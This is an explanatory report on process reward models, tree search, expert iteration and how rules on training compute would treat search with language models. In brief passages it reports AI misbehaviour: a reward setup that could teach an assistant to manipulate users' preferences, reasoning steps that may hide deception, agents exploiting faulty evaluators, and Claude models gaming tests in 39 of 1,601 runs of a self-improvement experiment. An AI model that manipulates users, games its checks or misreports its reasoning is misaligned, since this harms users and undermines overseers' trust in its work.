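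OpenAI presented process supervision as an advance in both safety and capability. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims that the method helps with alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The post adds that safety methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but that process supervision has a negative tax in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also scored higher.

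If governments halted research that makes general-purpose models more capable but permitted research that makes them safer, process supervision could reasonably be classified as either kind.

The best argument for permitting process supervision is that it avoids rewarding some kinds of manipulation that outcome rewards can encourage. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which could do well by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, a later change in their preferences does not raise the reward for the earlier action, so training does not favour the manipulation. Developers could patch outcome rewards, but only against tricks that people can detect. The team also expects mathematics to understate the difference, since wrong steps there usually spoil the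 answer, while manipulation can improve a satisfaction score. On this view, a halt that banned process supervision would push the developers of permitted systems towards outcome rewards, which are more dangerous.

This argument holds only if people rate the steps and understand them. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person can also rate a step by deferring to its results, which makes the feedback about outcomes. Math-Shepherd's labels are also about outcomes, since they reward whatever leads to the right answer, so the argument about manipulation does not cover them. The written steps also may not match the computation inside the model, a caution that Uesato and colleagues consider especially important where deception is possible.

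The most direct evidence for prohibition is how researchers measure success. Lightman and colleagues judge a reward model by how often it selects a solution with the right final answer. Under a repost of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the experiments were about capabilities and touched safety only by analogy. That fairly described the OpenAI results, though DeepMind's count of flawed reasoning behind right answers is modest direct evidence for the other side. A negative alignment tax gives a company a reason to adopt a safety method, but it is a problem for a halt, because every permitted improvement in safety would also raise capability. The gains could also exceed the level of the human annotators. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* trains a reward model on easier mathematics problems and uses it to score solutions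 to harder ones. It calls this "scalable alignment", and its stated question is how to keep improving systems that have surpassed human abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey subtitled "A Path toward Superintelligence", also covers process reward models.

Most research on process reward models is capability work, judged by its measured effects. The safety benefit has so far been mainly argued for rather than measured. The argument is strongest when humans rate the steps, but developers have been replacing human ratings with automatic labels. A ban on process reward models would also achieve less than it seems to, because verifiers trained only on outcomes can still learn to judge steps.

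A regulator could try to permit only human-labelled process supervision, or only its use for auditing a model's reasoning. Under any such rule, it would have trouble controlling how others used the results. OpenAI released its 800,000 human labels in May 2023 to encourage related research. By December, Wang and colleagues had used them to train a reward model that picked the best answers from an open model, as a baseline for comparison with their own automatic labels.

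## How does tree search work, and where has it succeeded with language models?

Tree search uses scores for unfinished solutions, such as those from a process reward model, to decide which solution to extend next. The question is the root of the tree and each branch adds a step, so solutions that begin the same way share their first steps. Best-of-N sampling generates every attempt separately from start to finish, even if it begins badly.

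### The four stages of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs of the mid-2000s. Each node in the tree is a position on the board, and each branch is a move. The program starts with the current position and repeats four stages, often thousands of times:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows branches already in the tree until it reaches a position with untried moves.
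2. Expansion: it adds a new position to the tree by making one of those moves.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the new position is. Early programs did this with a rollout, which means playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won.
4. Backup: it passes the result up to every position on the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average.

Suppose the program has visited a move 20 times with an average result of 0.50, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If the next visit ends in a win, the average becomes 11/21, or about 0.52. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

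The selection stage needs a rule for choosing among branches. If the program always took the branch with the highest average, it could abandon a good move after one unlucky rollout. If it tried all moves equally, it would waste most of its time on bad ones. The UCT rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, gives each branch the score

mean value + c·√(ln N / n)

and picks the highest. Here N is the number of visits to the parent position, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for branches that the program has tried little.

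For example, in a position with 100 visits and c = 1.4, branch A has a mean of 0.60 over 80 visits, and branch B has a mean of 0.50 over 20. A scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B scores 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17, so the program visits B. If B's mean stays at 0.50, the program will visit it 29 times in a row before going back to A. If c were below about 0.42, the program would have visited A instead.

### What AlphaGo and AlphaZero added

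A typical position in Go has around 250 legal moves, and random play from it reveals little about who is winning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added two neural networks to the search. A policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo still used rollouts alongside the value network, but its successor AlphaZero dropped them and used a single network for both estimates, trained entirely on games it played against itself.

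The selection rule in these programs, known as PUCT, includes the policy's probability P for each move:

mean value + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

If the visits and averages stay the same as before but the policy gives A 70% and B 10%, A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.07 = 0.57, so the program visits A. If the policy instead gave A 10% and B 70%, A would score 0.62 and B 0.97, so the program would visit B.

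The rules also treat untried moves differently. Under UCT, an unvisited branch has an infinite bonus, so the program must try every move once before it can concentrate on any. Under PUCT the bonus is finite, so the program can ignore a move to which the policy gives a very low probability. This makes search practical when there are too many moves to try them all.

The same code can search over text if a language model supplies the branches and something else supplies the values, because neither formula refers to a board or a game.

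### What changes when the tree holds text

A language model already works as a policy, since it assigns probabilities to continuations. Moves are harder to define. Each token could be a move, but an answer can run to thousands of tokens, most of which involve no real decision. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing designs by what a node holds. In some designs a node is the whole partial solution so far, and in others it is a state paired with a single next step. In a third group, each node is a complete solution and a branch is a revision of it. Smaller steps allow more precise guidance but make the tree larger and require more compute.

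*DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search while training a model and sets each move at 256 tokens. Each solution is limited to 16,384 tokens, so the tree is at most 64 moves deep. The paper tested move lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens and found that longer moves made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

The number of moves is also a problem. A chess program can list every legal move, but a language model can write a new continuation each time it runs. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, notes that most systems draw a fixed number of continuations at each node and treat those as the only moves. With five draws, a good step that the model produces 5% of the time has a 77% chance of being missing from the tree, and further search below that node can't recover it.

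The values are even harder to determine. The rules of chess determine who won a rollout, but finishing a solution to a new mathematics problem doesn't reveal whether it is right. Wei and colleagues describe several substitutes: a trained value model or process reward model, tests on code, a vote among finished solutions, or the language model's rating of its own work. One system they cover, AlphaLLM, uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process score and an outcome score.

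Even where the right answer is known, rollouts take a lot of compute. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a tree search on a single mathematics problem, which estimated the value of each partial solution by having the model complete it many times. One tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and took up to half an hour. The search also kept backtracking from partial solutions that already had the maximum score of 1.0, which the paper attributes to the exploration bonus. The researchers then tested a cheaper best-first search, which extends the most promising node.

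The backup step, which passes scores up the tree, can also be changed. A problem-solver needs only one good solution, and averaging can hide it. A branch that leads to one working program and nine broken ones has an average score of 0.1 but a maximum of 1. Wei and colleagues recommend passing up the maximum when the verifier gives a yes or no, as with code, and the average when scores vary a lot. With a noisy scorer, taking the maximum would favour whichever node the scorer overrated most, a weakness that best-of-N sampling shares.

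### Beam search and Tree of Thoughts

Beam search is a simpler way to search over partial solutions. The program keeps a fixed number of them, called the beam width. With a width of two and three continuations each, it scores six candidates at every step, keeps the best two and deletes the rest. The amount of computation is easy to predict, but the program can never return to a deleted candidate. In the fence example, a scorer might wrongly rank the perimeter step third, and beam search would then delete it and lose the sound solution. Monte Carlo tree search would keep that step in the tree and could return to it if the other branches later scored badly.

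Tree of Thoughts, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no trained scorer. The program prompts a language model for several possible next steps, called thoughts, and then prompts a model to rate them. According to Wei and colleagues, the ratings can guide a beam search or a depth-first search. In the depth-first version, the program follows one line of reasoning, drops it if the rating gets too low, and returns to an earlier alternative.

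*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes such strategies as too simple for large search spaces and presents Monte Carlo tree search as the solution. Wei and colleagues think Tree of Thoughts does well when time is short or the ratings are well calibrated, while Monte Carlo tree search is more robust when early ratings are sparse or misleading, because it revises its estimates as results come in.

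### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* lists Monte Carlo tree search, along with process reward models, among its unsuccessful attempts. Inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the team prompted the language model to tag its reasoning steps so that the program could search over them. A previously trained value model guided the search for answers to a set of questions. The team then trained both models on the results and repeated the process, hoping to start each round with better models.

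DeepSeek gives two reasons for the failure. First, the space of possible texts is exponentially larger than the space of chess positions. The team limited how far the search could extend each node to keep it manageable, but this could leave the model stuck on a mediocre solution when better ones lay outside the part it explored. Second, the value model guides every step, so its errors affect the whole search, and the team found it inherently difficult to train one that could judge fine differences between steps. AlphaGo had improved by training progressively better value models, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that with text.

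The team reports no scores for this experiment, so it is hard to tell how far the results fell short. They write that tree search can improve answers at inference when paired with a value model trained beforehand. Their attempt to keep improving the model through its own searches failed, but they caution that this does not prove the approach can't work.

DeepSeek got some of the behaviour it wanted in another way, by using reinforcement learning on final answers. This taught R1 to check its steps, backtrack and try alternatives within one long answer, without an outside program to manage a tree or score the branches. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, and more than 18,000 on the hardest ones. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts, so searching over several answers could still help. The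 team suggests that voting or tree search could complement the long reasoning.

### Steps that a program can check

In the same month, a team at Microsoft Research Asia reported success with a similar loop in *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A small language model searched for solutions to 747,000 mathematics problems, guided by a process reward model of similar size. Four rounds of search and training improved both models. By the end, a 7-billion-parameter model using search scored 90.0% on MATH, compared with 58.8% for the original model, and solved 8 of the 15 problems on the AIME. Its MATH score was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

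Two features of the design address the difficulties that DeepSeek described. First, each step pairs an explanation with Python code, and the program runs the code to verify the step, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains. This gives the steps clear boundaries and removes some of the bad ones. It can't catch every error, because code that computes the length of the garden fence as 4 × 4 still runs. Second, the reward model is trained on preferences between steps instead of exact scores. It is usually easier to decide which of two steps is better than whether a step deserves 0.7 or 0.8.

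The rise from 58.8% to 90.0% combines the effects of training and search, so it doesn't measure what search alone added. DeepSeek reached that level without tree search by training a model of the same size to imitate solutions that R1 had generated. That model scored 92.8% on 500 MATH problems and 55.5% on AIME 2024 in a single attempt. Guan and colleagues report that they did not use this kind of imitation, known as distillation, although a much larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, generated the training data for their first round.

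Formal mathematics allows much stricter checking. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Users build proofs in Lean with tactics, short commands that transform the statements still to be proved. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches over these tactics. When AlphaProof tries a tactic, Lean either rejects it or returns the exact state that results. A completed proof has to pass Lean's check, so a wrong argument can't count as a success, even if it sounds confident.

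A network with 3 billion parameters guides AlphaProof's search. It reads the current state and produces a list of promising tactics and a value. The training reward is −1 for each tactic used, so the value estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Some tactics split a statement into several parts that all need proofs, which doesn't happen in chess or Go. AlphaProof therefore uses an AND–OR tree, in which only one of the alternative tactics has to succeed, but every part of a split must be proved. The value of a split is the value of the part with the longest remaining proof. If one part needs three more tactics and another needs five, the value is −5 rather than the sum, −8.

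Tactics are pieces of text, so AlphaProof can't list every possible tactic, just as an ordinary language model can't list every possible next sentence. Instead, it samples some tactics at each state and samples more along the most important paths. The advantage of using Lean is that the effect of each tactic is certain.

The share of problems solved rose steadily with more search. Increasing the budget 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips, raised it by more than 10 percentage points, both on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on problems from the Putnam competition. The quality of the network mattered at least as much. The final version solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. Its main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days.

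At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). The computation took days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained itself on variants of each problem. This training goes beyond inference-time search because it changes the model's weights. In benchmark tests, it raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points compared with 12 hours of search.

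Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, AlphaProof can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. People translated the benchmark problems by hand to avoid this.

### Searching over complete answers

Tree search can use complete answers as nodes, which removes the need to estimate the value of unfinished ones. Misaki and colleagues do this for programming. Each node is a full program, and its score is the share of public tests it passes. The language model extends a node by revising its program based on the test results.

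Adaptive branching, a method from Misaki and colleagues, lets the tree grow as wide as the results justify. At every node, the search can either generate a new program or revise an existing one. UCT can't compare these options because the "new program" branch has no visits to count. Adaptive branching instead uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each option's score, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes picked even if its average is low.

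One version models scores with a Beta distribution whose two parameters both start at 0.5. Each result adds its score to the first parameter and one minus its score to the second. After three programs with scores of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the parameters are 1.5 and 2.5, and the expected score is 1.5/(1.5 + 2.5), or about 0.38.

Misaki and colleagues compared adaptive branching with best-of-N sampling and with standard Monte Carlo tree search that generated five new programs at each expansion. They used Code Contest, a set of competitive programming problems, and measured success on hidden tests. With GPT-4o and 128 calls to the model, adaptive branching solved more problems than either alternative. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and adaptive branching did better only with more. On three machine-learning competitions, it generally beat best-of-N sampling,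 although one version did slightly worse on one of them. The advantage therefore depends on making many model calls and having a score that gives useful feedback.

A later comparison also favours revising complete solutions. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) prompts a model to turn earlier solutions into new ones and to write small programs that check them. This method had the best average accuracy on AIME problems and competitive programming. Most of the search methods tested, which included Monte Carlo tree search with a prompted step scorer, did much better than a single attempt. However, the best-performing method was the paper's own, and the step scorer in the tree search was only the answering model with a different prompt.

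Searching over complete answers can also work without an exact checker. *MaxProof*, from the Chinese company MiniMax, claims that the company's M3 model exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. M3 used evolutionary search with a trained verifier. DeepSeekMath-V2 had earlier revised complete proofs in a similar way.

### Does success depend on exact checking and well-defined moves?

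Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, mainly in mathematics and code. Studies in those areas report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, while open-ended writing improves little. The cases Wei and colleagues list where search isn't worth the compute or makes answers worse include easy problems, scorers that track correctness poorly, and checks that use so much compute that little is left for exploring.

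Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, however, because best-of-N sampling usually beats it too. To find out what the tree adds, researchers need to compare tree search with best-of-N using the same verifier and the same compute budget. Wei and colleagues propose estimating the budget as two operations per parameter per token for both the generator and the scorer, plus the compute used by any other checks. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A scorer of the same size that reads them all would double the total, so a study that counts only the generated tokens would miss half the compute.

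*From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which develops a way to label training data for process reward models, tests both procedures with the same verifiers. One set of results gives these average accuracies over four collections of mathematics problems:

| Verifier | Best-of-N | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, automatic labels | 25.1% | 24.4% |
| Trained on OpenAI's human step labels | 25.2% | 27.1% |
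| Trained with the paper's own method | 27.2% | 28.5% |

With the weakest verifier, tree search did slightly worse than best-of-N sampling, and with the two better ones it did one or two points better. Switching verifiers changed tree search's accuracy by about four points. In another set of runs, the best verifier gave 23.4% with best-of-N sampling and 23.8% with tree search. At least for learned verifiers, the choice of verifier mattered more than the choice between tree search and best-of-N sampling.

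Exact checking of final answers isn't enough for a search over steps. DeepSeek had such checks, but its tree search still failed, probably because the team lacked reliable values for unfinished solutions. If the results from MiniMax and DeepSeekMath-V2 hold up, exact checking isn't always necessary either, since both relied on trained verifiers. But those systems compared whole proofs, which a verifier can read from beginning to end.

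Moves can be well defined even when the options are unlimited, as with AlphaProof's tactics. Well-defined moves help because the program can determine exactly where a step ends and what state it leads to, which gives a value model precise states to learn from. Python code gives rStar-Math a weaker form of the same advantage. The evidence fits a narrower claim than the one about exact checking: tree search helps when the program can reliably score the contents of its nodes. The systems also differ in their models, training and budgets, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of AlphaProof's success is due to Lean and how much to 80,000 TPU-days of training.

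## How much capability does search add, and when does it become training?

Search can improve a fixed model's answers as much as several times more training would. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues measured such gains by the amount of training compute needed to match them. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that using inference compute well, for example by generating several answers and choosing among them, can help more than using a larger model. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) cites that result in support of its own search system, which held the top verified score on a hard reasoning benchmark in February 2026. The two older studies predate o1 and other models trained to reason at length, so their results may not apply to current systems.

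### How much training is a search worth?

A rough exchange rate comes from Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. On the estimates he uses, ten times as much inference compute on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An earlier version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this into a rule of thumb:

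effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute (four orders of magnitude more) would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That is close to the 10²⁷ in Ord's example. But the two ends of the estimated range give 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

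Gains also tend to level off after a few orders of magnitude, so a factor of 10,000 may be more than a given method can use. Ord thinks getting past these plateaus takes substantial research and engineering. If he is right, research on search methods matters most at the upper end, where extra chips no longer help without a better method.

Whether search or extra training uses less computation depends on how often people use the model. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train uses about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 700-token answer, at two operations per parameter per token. Ten times as much inference adds 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to every answer, while 3 to 10 times as much training adds 2 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP once. Search therefore uses less computation in total until the model has answered between about two and ten billion questions. Extra training usually goes into a larger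 model, which needs more computation for each answer, so the break-even point would be even higher.

A company with a fixed number of chips can't search this hard for everyone. Ord notes that using 100 times as much inference per task cuts the number of tasks a new model can take on at once by 99%. This limit hardly matters to someone with a few valuable problems.

### Twenty points for twenty times the cost

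ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses. Land, an independent researcher, built his system from three commercial models without training any of them further. For a hard puzzle, his program draws 29 candidates: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some prompts give the grids as text, some as a picture, and some ask for code that performs the transformation. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the program skips the rest.

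Three more runs of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each one reads all the candidates with their reasoning and names a first and a second choice, worth two points and one. The program submits the two grids with the most points. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the system on puzzles that it keeps private. These were the scores when it announced the result:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
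|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's refinement system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's abstract attributes the 54.0% to Gemini 3 Pro on its own, but his table lists it under Poetiq, a company that built a search system around the model. His comparison has no score for Gemini 3 alone.

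The system scored 20 percentage points higher than the best setting of GPT-5.2 and cost about 20 times as much. Land suspects that failed calls and retries inflated the cost of this verified run, as they did in a separate run on the public puzzles, where 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed. The public run cost $19.69 per puzzle, about ten times as much as GPT-5.2 alone, and scored 76.1%, although Land had tuned the system on those puzzles. Spending more doesn't by itself produce a 20-point gain. GPT-5.2 Pro, Poetiq's system and Deep Think cost 8 to 40 times as much as GPT-5.2, and none beat it by more than about one point.

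The public run suggests that most of the gain came from having many varied candidates. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids, and the system solved 128. A majority vote over the same candidates would have solved 120, or 72%. The judges solved the other eight, seven by picking right answers that the vote would have missed and one by combining parts of wrong candidates. On one puzzle, seven of the ten picture prompts led to the right answer and none of the eleven code prompts did, while on another only code worked.

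Each full run cost about $2,400. Land did not test how well twenty ordinary runs of GPT-5.2 would have done for the same money, or what happens when one of the three models is removed. Without those tests, we can't separate the effect of search from the effect of pooling different models.

### A loop that redesigns quantum circuits

In October 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the quantum-computing company QuEra reported a different kind of search, for quantum circuits (the sequences of operations a quantum computer carries out) that need fewer resources. According to Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026), they described eight tasks in ordinary language to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model wrote each circuit as a Python program. A separate evaluator checked the circuit and measured the resources it needed by multiplying the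 number of qubits (a quantum computer's units of memory) by the number of Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive operation). The model then used the results to write the next version. The team chose circuits that an ordinary computer can test efficiently, so no attempt needed quantum hardware.

For seven of the tasks, the search found circuits with both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that combined qubit and gate requirements fell by factors ranging from 4.1, for a chemistry routine, to more than 9,100, for a decoder used in an optimisation algorithm. The decoder's qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395. The eighth task was modular inversion, a kind of division that accounts for most of the resources used by some number-theory algorithms. A 53-hour run produced a design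 with 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier one, but 12% more qubits.

These figures depend on what the researchers compared and how much error they allowed. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that other earlier designs for the eighth task already used fewer gates but needed many more qubits. One of the new decoders also saves memory by allowing failure on about one input in ten thousand. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the evaluator tested only samples of the inputs. The search was not fully automatic. In early experiments the model tended to stay with familiar approaches, so the researchers made it develop several in parallel and occasionally prompted it to look more widely.

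The headline numbers compare the new circuits with human designs, not with what Claude Mythos 5 would write in a single attempt, so they reflect the combined effect of the model, the evaluator and the search. A follow-up by Sharma and Lau (2026), *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, shows how hard it is to separate these contributions. They used the same kind of loop on circuits that price financial contracts and cut the combined cost by factors of 2.39 and 4.84 against their own reference designs. When they changed the assumptions about the assets' prices, one circuit lost its advantage, and a new search recovered a factor of only 1.35. They also disclose that the files available to the model contained the mathematical identity behind one of their main designs. In their view, judging the search against other design methods would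 take repeated comparisons with matched budgets.

Much of the human effort in such a loop goes into the evaluator. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) treats building and validating the evaluator as part of the method. The researchers froze and validated each evaluator before any agent submitted a solution, because an agent could exploit a faulty evaluator instead of finding a better circuit.

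### Do reasoning models still need outside search?

Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, already try alternatives and check their work within a single answer. On ARC-AGI-2, more of this internal reasoning was a far cheaper way to improve than outside search. Moving GPT-5.2 from the high to the extra-high reasoning setting added 9.6 points for 51 cents a puzzle, while Land's system added another 20 points for about $37. With a small budget, it makes sense to turn up the reasoning setting first and add an outside search only if that isn't enough.

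Longer reasoning can also use a lot of compute. According to a chart that Forethought reproduces, OpenAI's o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. It scored between 76% and 88%, while o1-mini and o1-preview scored between 8% and 13%. But the models were trained differently, so the chart doesn't show how much of the difference came from longer reasoning.

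The advantage of outside search may shrink as models improve. Land expects the gap between a system like his and its best single model to narrow, and he reports that models released after he submitted the system in December 2025 had already closed part of it at a fraction of the cost. Stronger models can also reduce the number of rounds a search needs. FunSearch, an earlier method from Google DeepMind, relied on many rounds of calls to fairly weak models. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) used frontier models for only a few rounds and found good circuits more quickly and reliably within a limited budget. The researchers still needed the loop and its evaluator.

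None of these studies gave a reasoning model and an outside search the same budget on the same problems. Whether longer reasoning can replace the search probably depends on what the outside program contributes. If it only draws more answers and takes a vote, longer reasoning may well replace it. An evaluator that runs a circuit and returns its cost gives the model a fact it might get wrong by reasoning alone, and the quantum results suggest that this still helps strong models.

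### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches

So far the model's weights have stayed fixed. A developer can also train the model on the better answers that a search finds, so that the next search starts from a better model. Researchers call this expert iteration. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program whose method AlphaZero later extended to other games. It began with a randomly initialised network and no human games. As Ord describes it, the training repeated three steps:

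1. Two copies of the current network play 25,000 games against each other, using Monte Carlo tree search to choose their moves.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its move predictions come closer to the choices of the search, and its estimates of who will win come closer to the actual results.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next 25,000 games.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance of being the best, but the search looks further ahead and makes 60 of its 100 visits to that move. Training then pushes the network's prediction towards 60%. The next time a similar position comes up, the search will examine the move early and have more visits left for the positions that follow it.

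After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It reached its plateau after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. Its Elo rating was then 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. A 400-point Elo lead means ten-to-one odds in favour of the stronger player.

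Without any search, the final network had a rating of 3,055. Training had therefore taken it from no knowledge of the game to the level of a professional playing on intuition alone. Search added another 2,130 points, which, taken literally, means odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. In Go, at least, the network still needed search to play at full strength, even after learning from it.

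Thomas Anthony and colleagues developed the same loop independently, as did Paul Christiano in work on AI safety. Ord uses Christiano's terms. "Amplification" means improving a model's output with extra inference, and "distillation" means training a model to match that output without the extra inference. A company that distils successfully pays for the search once, and every later user gets the better answers at the ordinary price.

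### The same loop with language models

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is best-of-N sampling with a training step added. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 programming problems 2% of the time. With 100 attempts at each problem, it writes 100,000 programs, of which about 2,000 are correct. The developer keeps the programs that pass the tests and trains the model on them. If the success rate rises to 10%, a later search needs about 30 attempts per problem instead of 150 for a 95% chance of finding a correct program. A second round of the same size would also produce about five times as many correct programs to train on.

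The loop inherits the weaknesses of the search. A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. If the tests accept 1% of wrong programs, about 980 wrong programs will pass along with the 2,000 right ones and make up about a third of the training data. When a search serves a single user, a false positive makes one answer wrong, but here it can teach the model to repeat the mistake.

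Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which DeepSeek used for R1, also uses the failures. One common version samples several answers to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If 2 of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.125, so each passing answer counts as +0.875 and each failing answer as −0.125. If all 16 fail, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

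It is unclear how much language models can improve through repeated rounds of search and training. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no AI company had yet been seen to use repeated amplification and distillation successfully with language models, and that the process might level off quickly or work only in areas such as mathematics and code. The results so far fit the possibility that it works only in some areas. The small models in rStar-Math improved over four rounds in mathematics, while DeepSeek's attempt to do the same with tree search failed. Using more compute does not guarantee large gains either. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, and Ord judges that its performance does not seem to have improved much as a result.

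A loop can also search over training methods instead of answers. Proposing and testing a candidate can then involve training a model, so there is no clear point at which search ends and training begins. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes how Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more powerful model. Over roughly 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ideas and arrived at a training method that used about 2,400 examples. The method brought the early model much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on the ten behaviour problems Anthropic tested. People chose the problems, supplied the computing power and judged the results. Anthropic found cheating, including attempts to game the tests, in 39 of the 1,601 automated runs in the wider experiment.

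### One program, two legal categories

Ord calls inference that serves users' requests "inference-at-deployment" and inference that produces material for training "inference-during-training". The search code can be identical in both cases.

Suppose a company runs its function-writing search for customers in the morning. For each request, it draws fifty programs, tests them and returns the best one. The weights don't change, so a rule on training doesn't apply. In the afternoon, the company runs the same code on ten million practice problems, saves one passing program for each, and trains the model on the saved programs. The company has now started a training run, even though the model, the search procedure and the tests are the same as in the morning.

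Whether a compute threshold covers that run depends on what the rule counts. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, generating 500 million programs takes about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over the ten million saved programs takes only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A rule covering any new training above 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would begin monitoring, would therefore cover the run if it counted the search, but not if it counted only the changes to the weights. According to Ord, the EU AI Act counts inference used during training as training compute.

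A search can also use the results of earlier attempts to guide later ones without any training. *Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models* (2026) describes a system that does this by keeping a memory of earlier results. It has no training set and no access to the gradients that training uses to adjust weights. This is learning in the ordinary sense, as the paper's title suggests, but a rule that defines training as a change to the weights would not cover it.

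The company might also not know when it runs the search which category the work will fall into. It could keep the customers' programs and test results for debugging, then decide months later to train on them. The computation was inference at deployment when it took place, and inspecting the code or the chips would not have shown otherwise. To count it as training compute afterwards, a regulator would need records of how the company generated the data and later used it.

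## What else depends on the same algorithms?

Most of the search algorithms that a company might run for its customers, or to make training data, are older than language models. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. By 2006, researchers in speech recognition, machine translation and computer Go had published beam search, Monte Carlo tree search and a close relative of best-of-N sampling. People still research these procedures and use them for work unrelated to language models.

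### Fifty years of generating and testing

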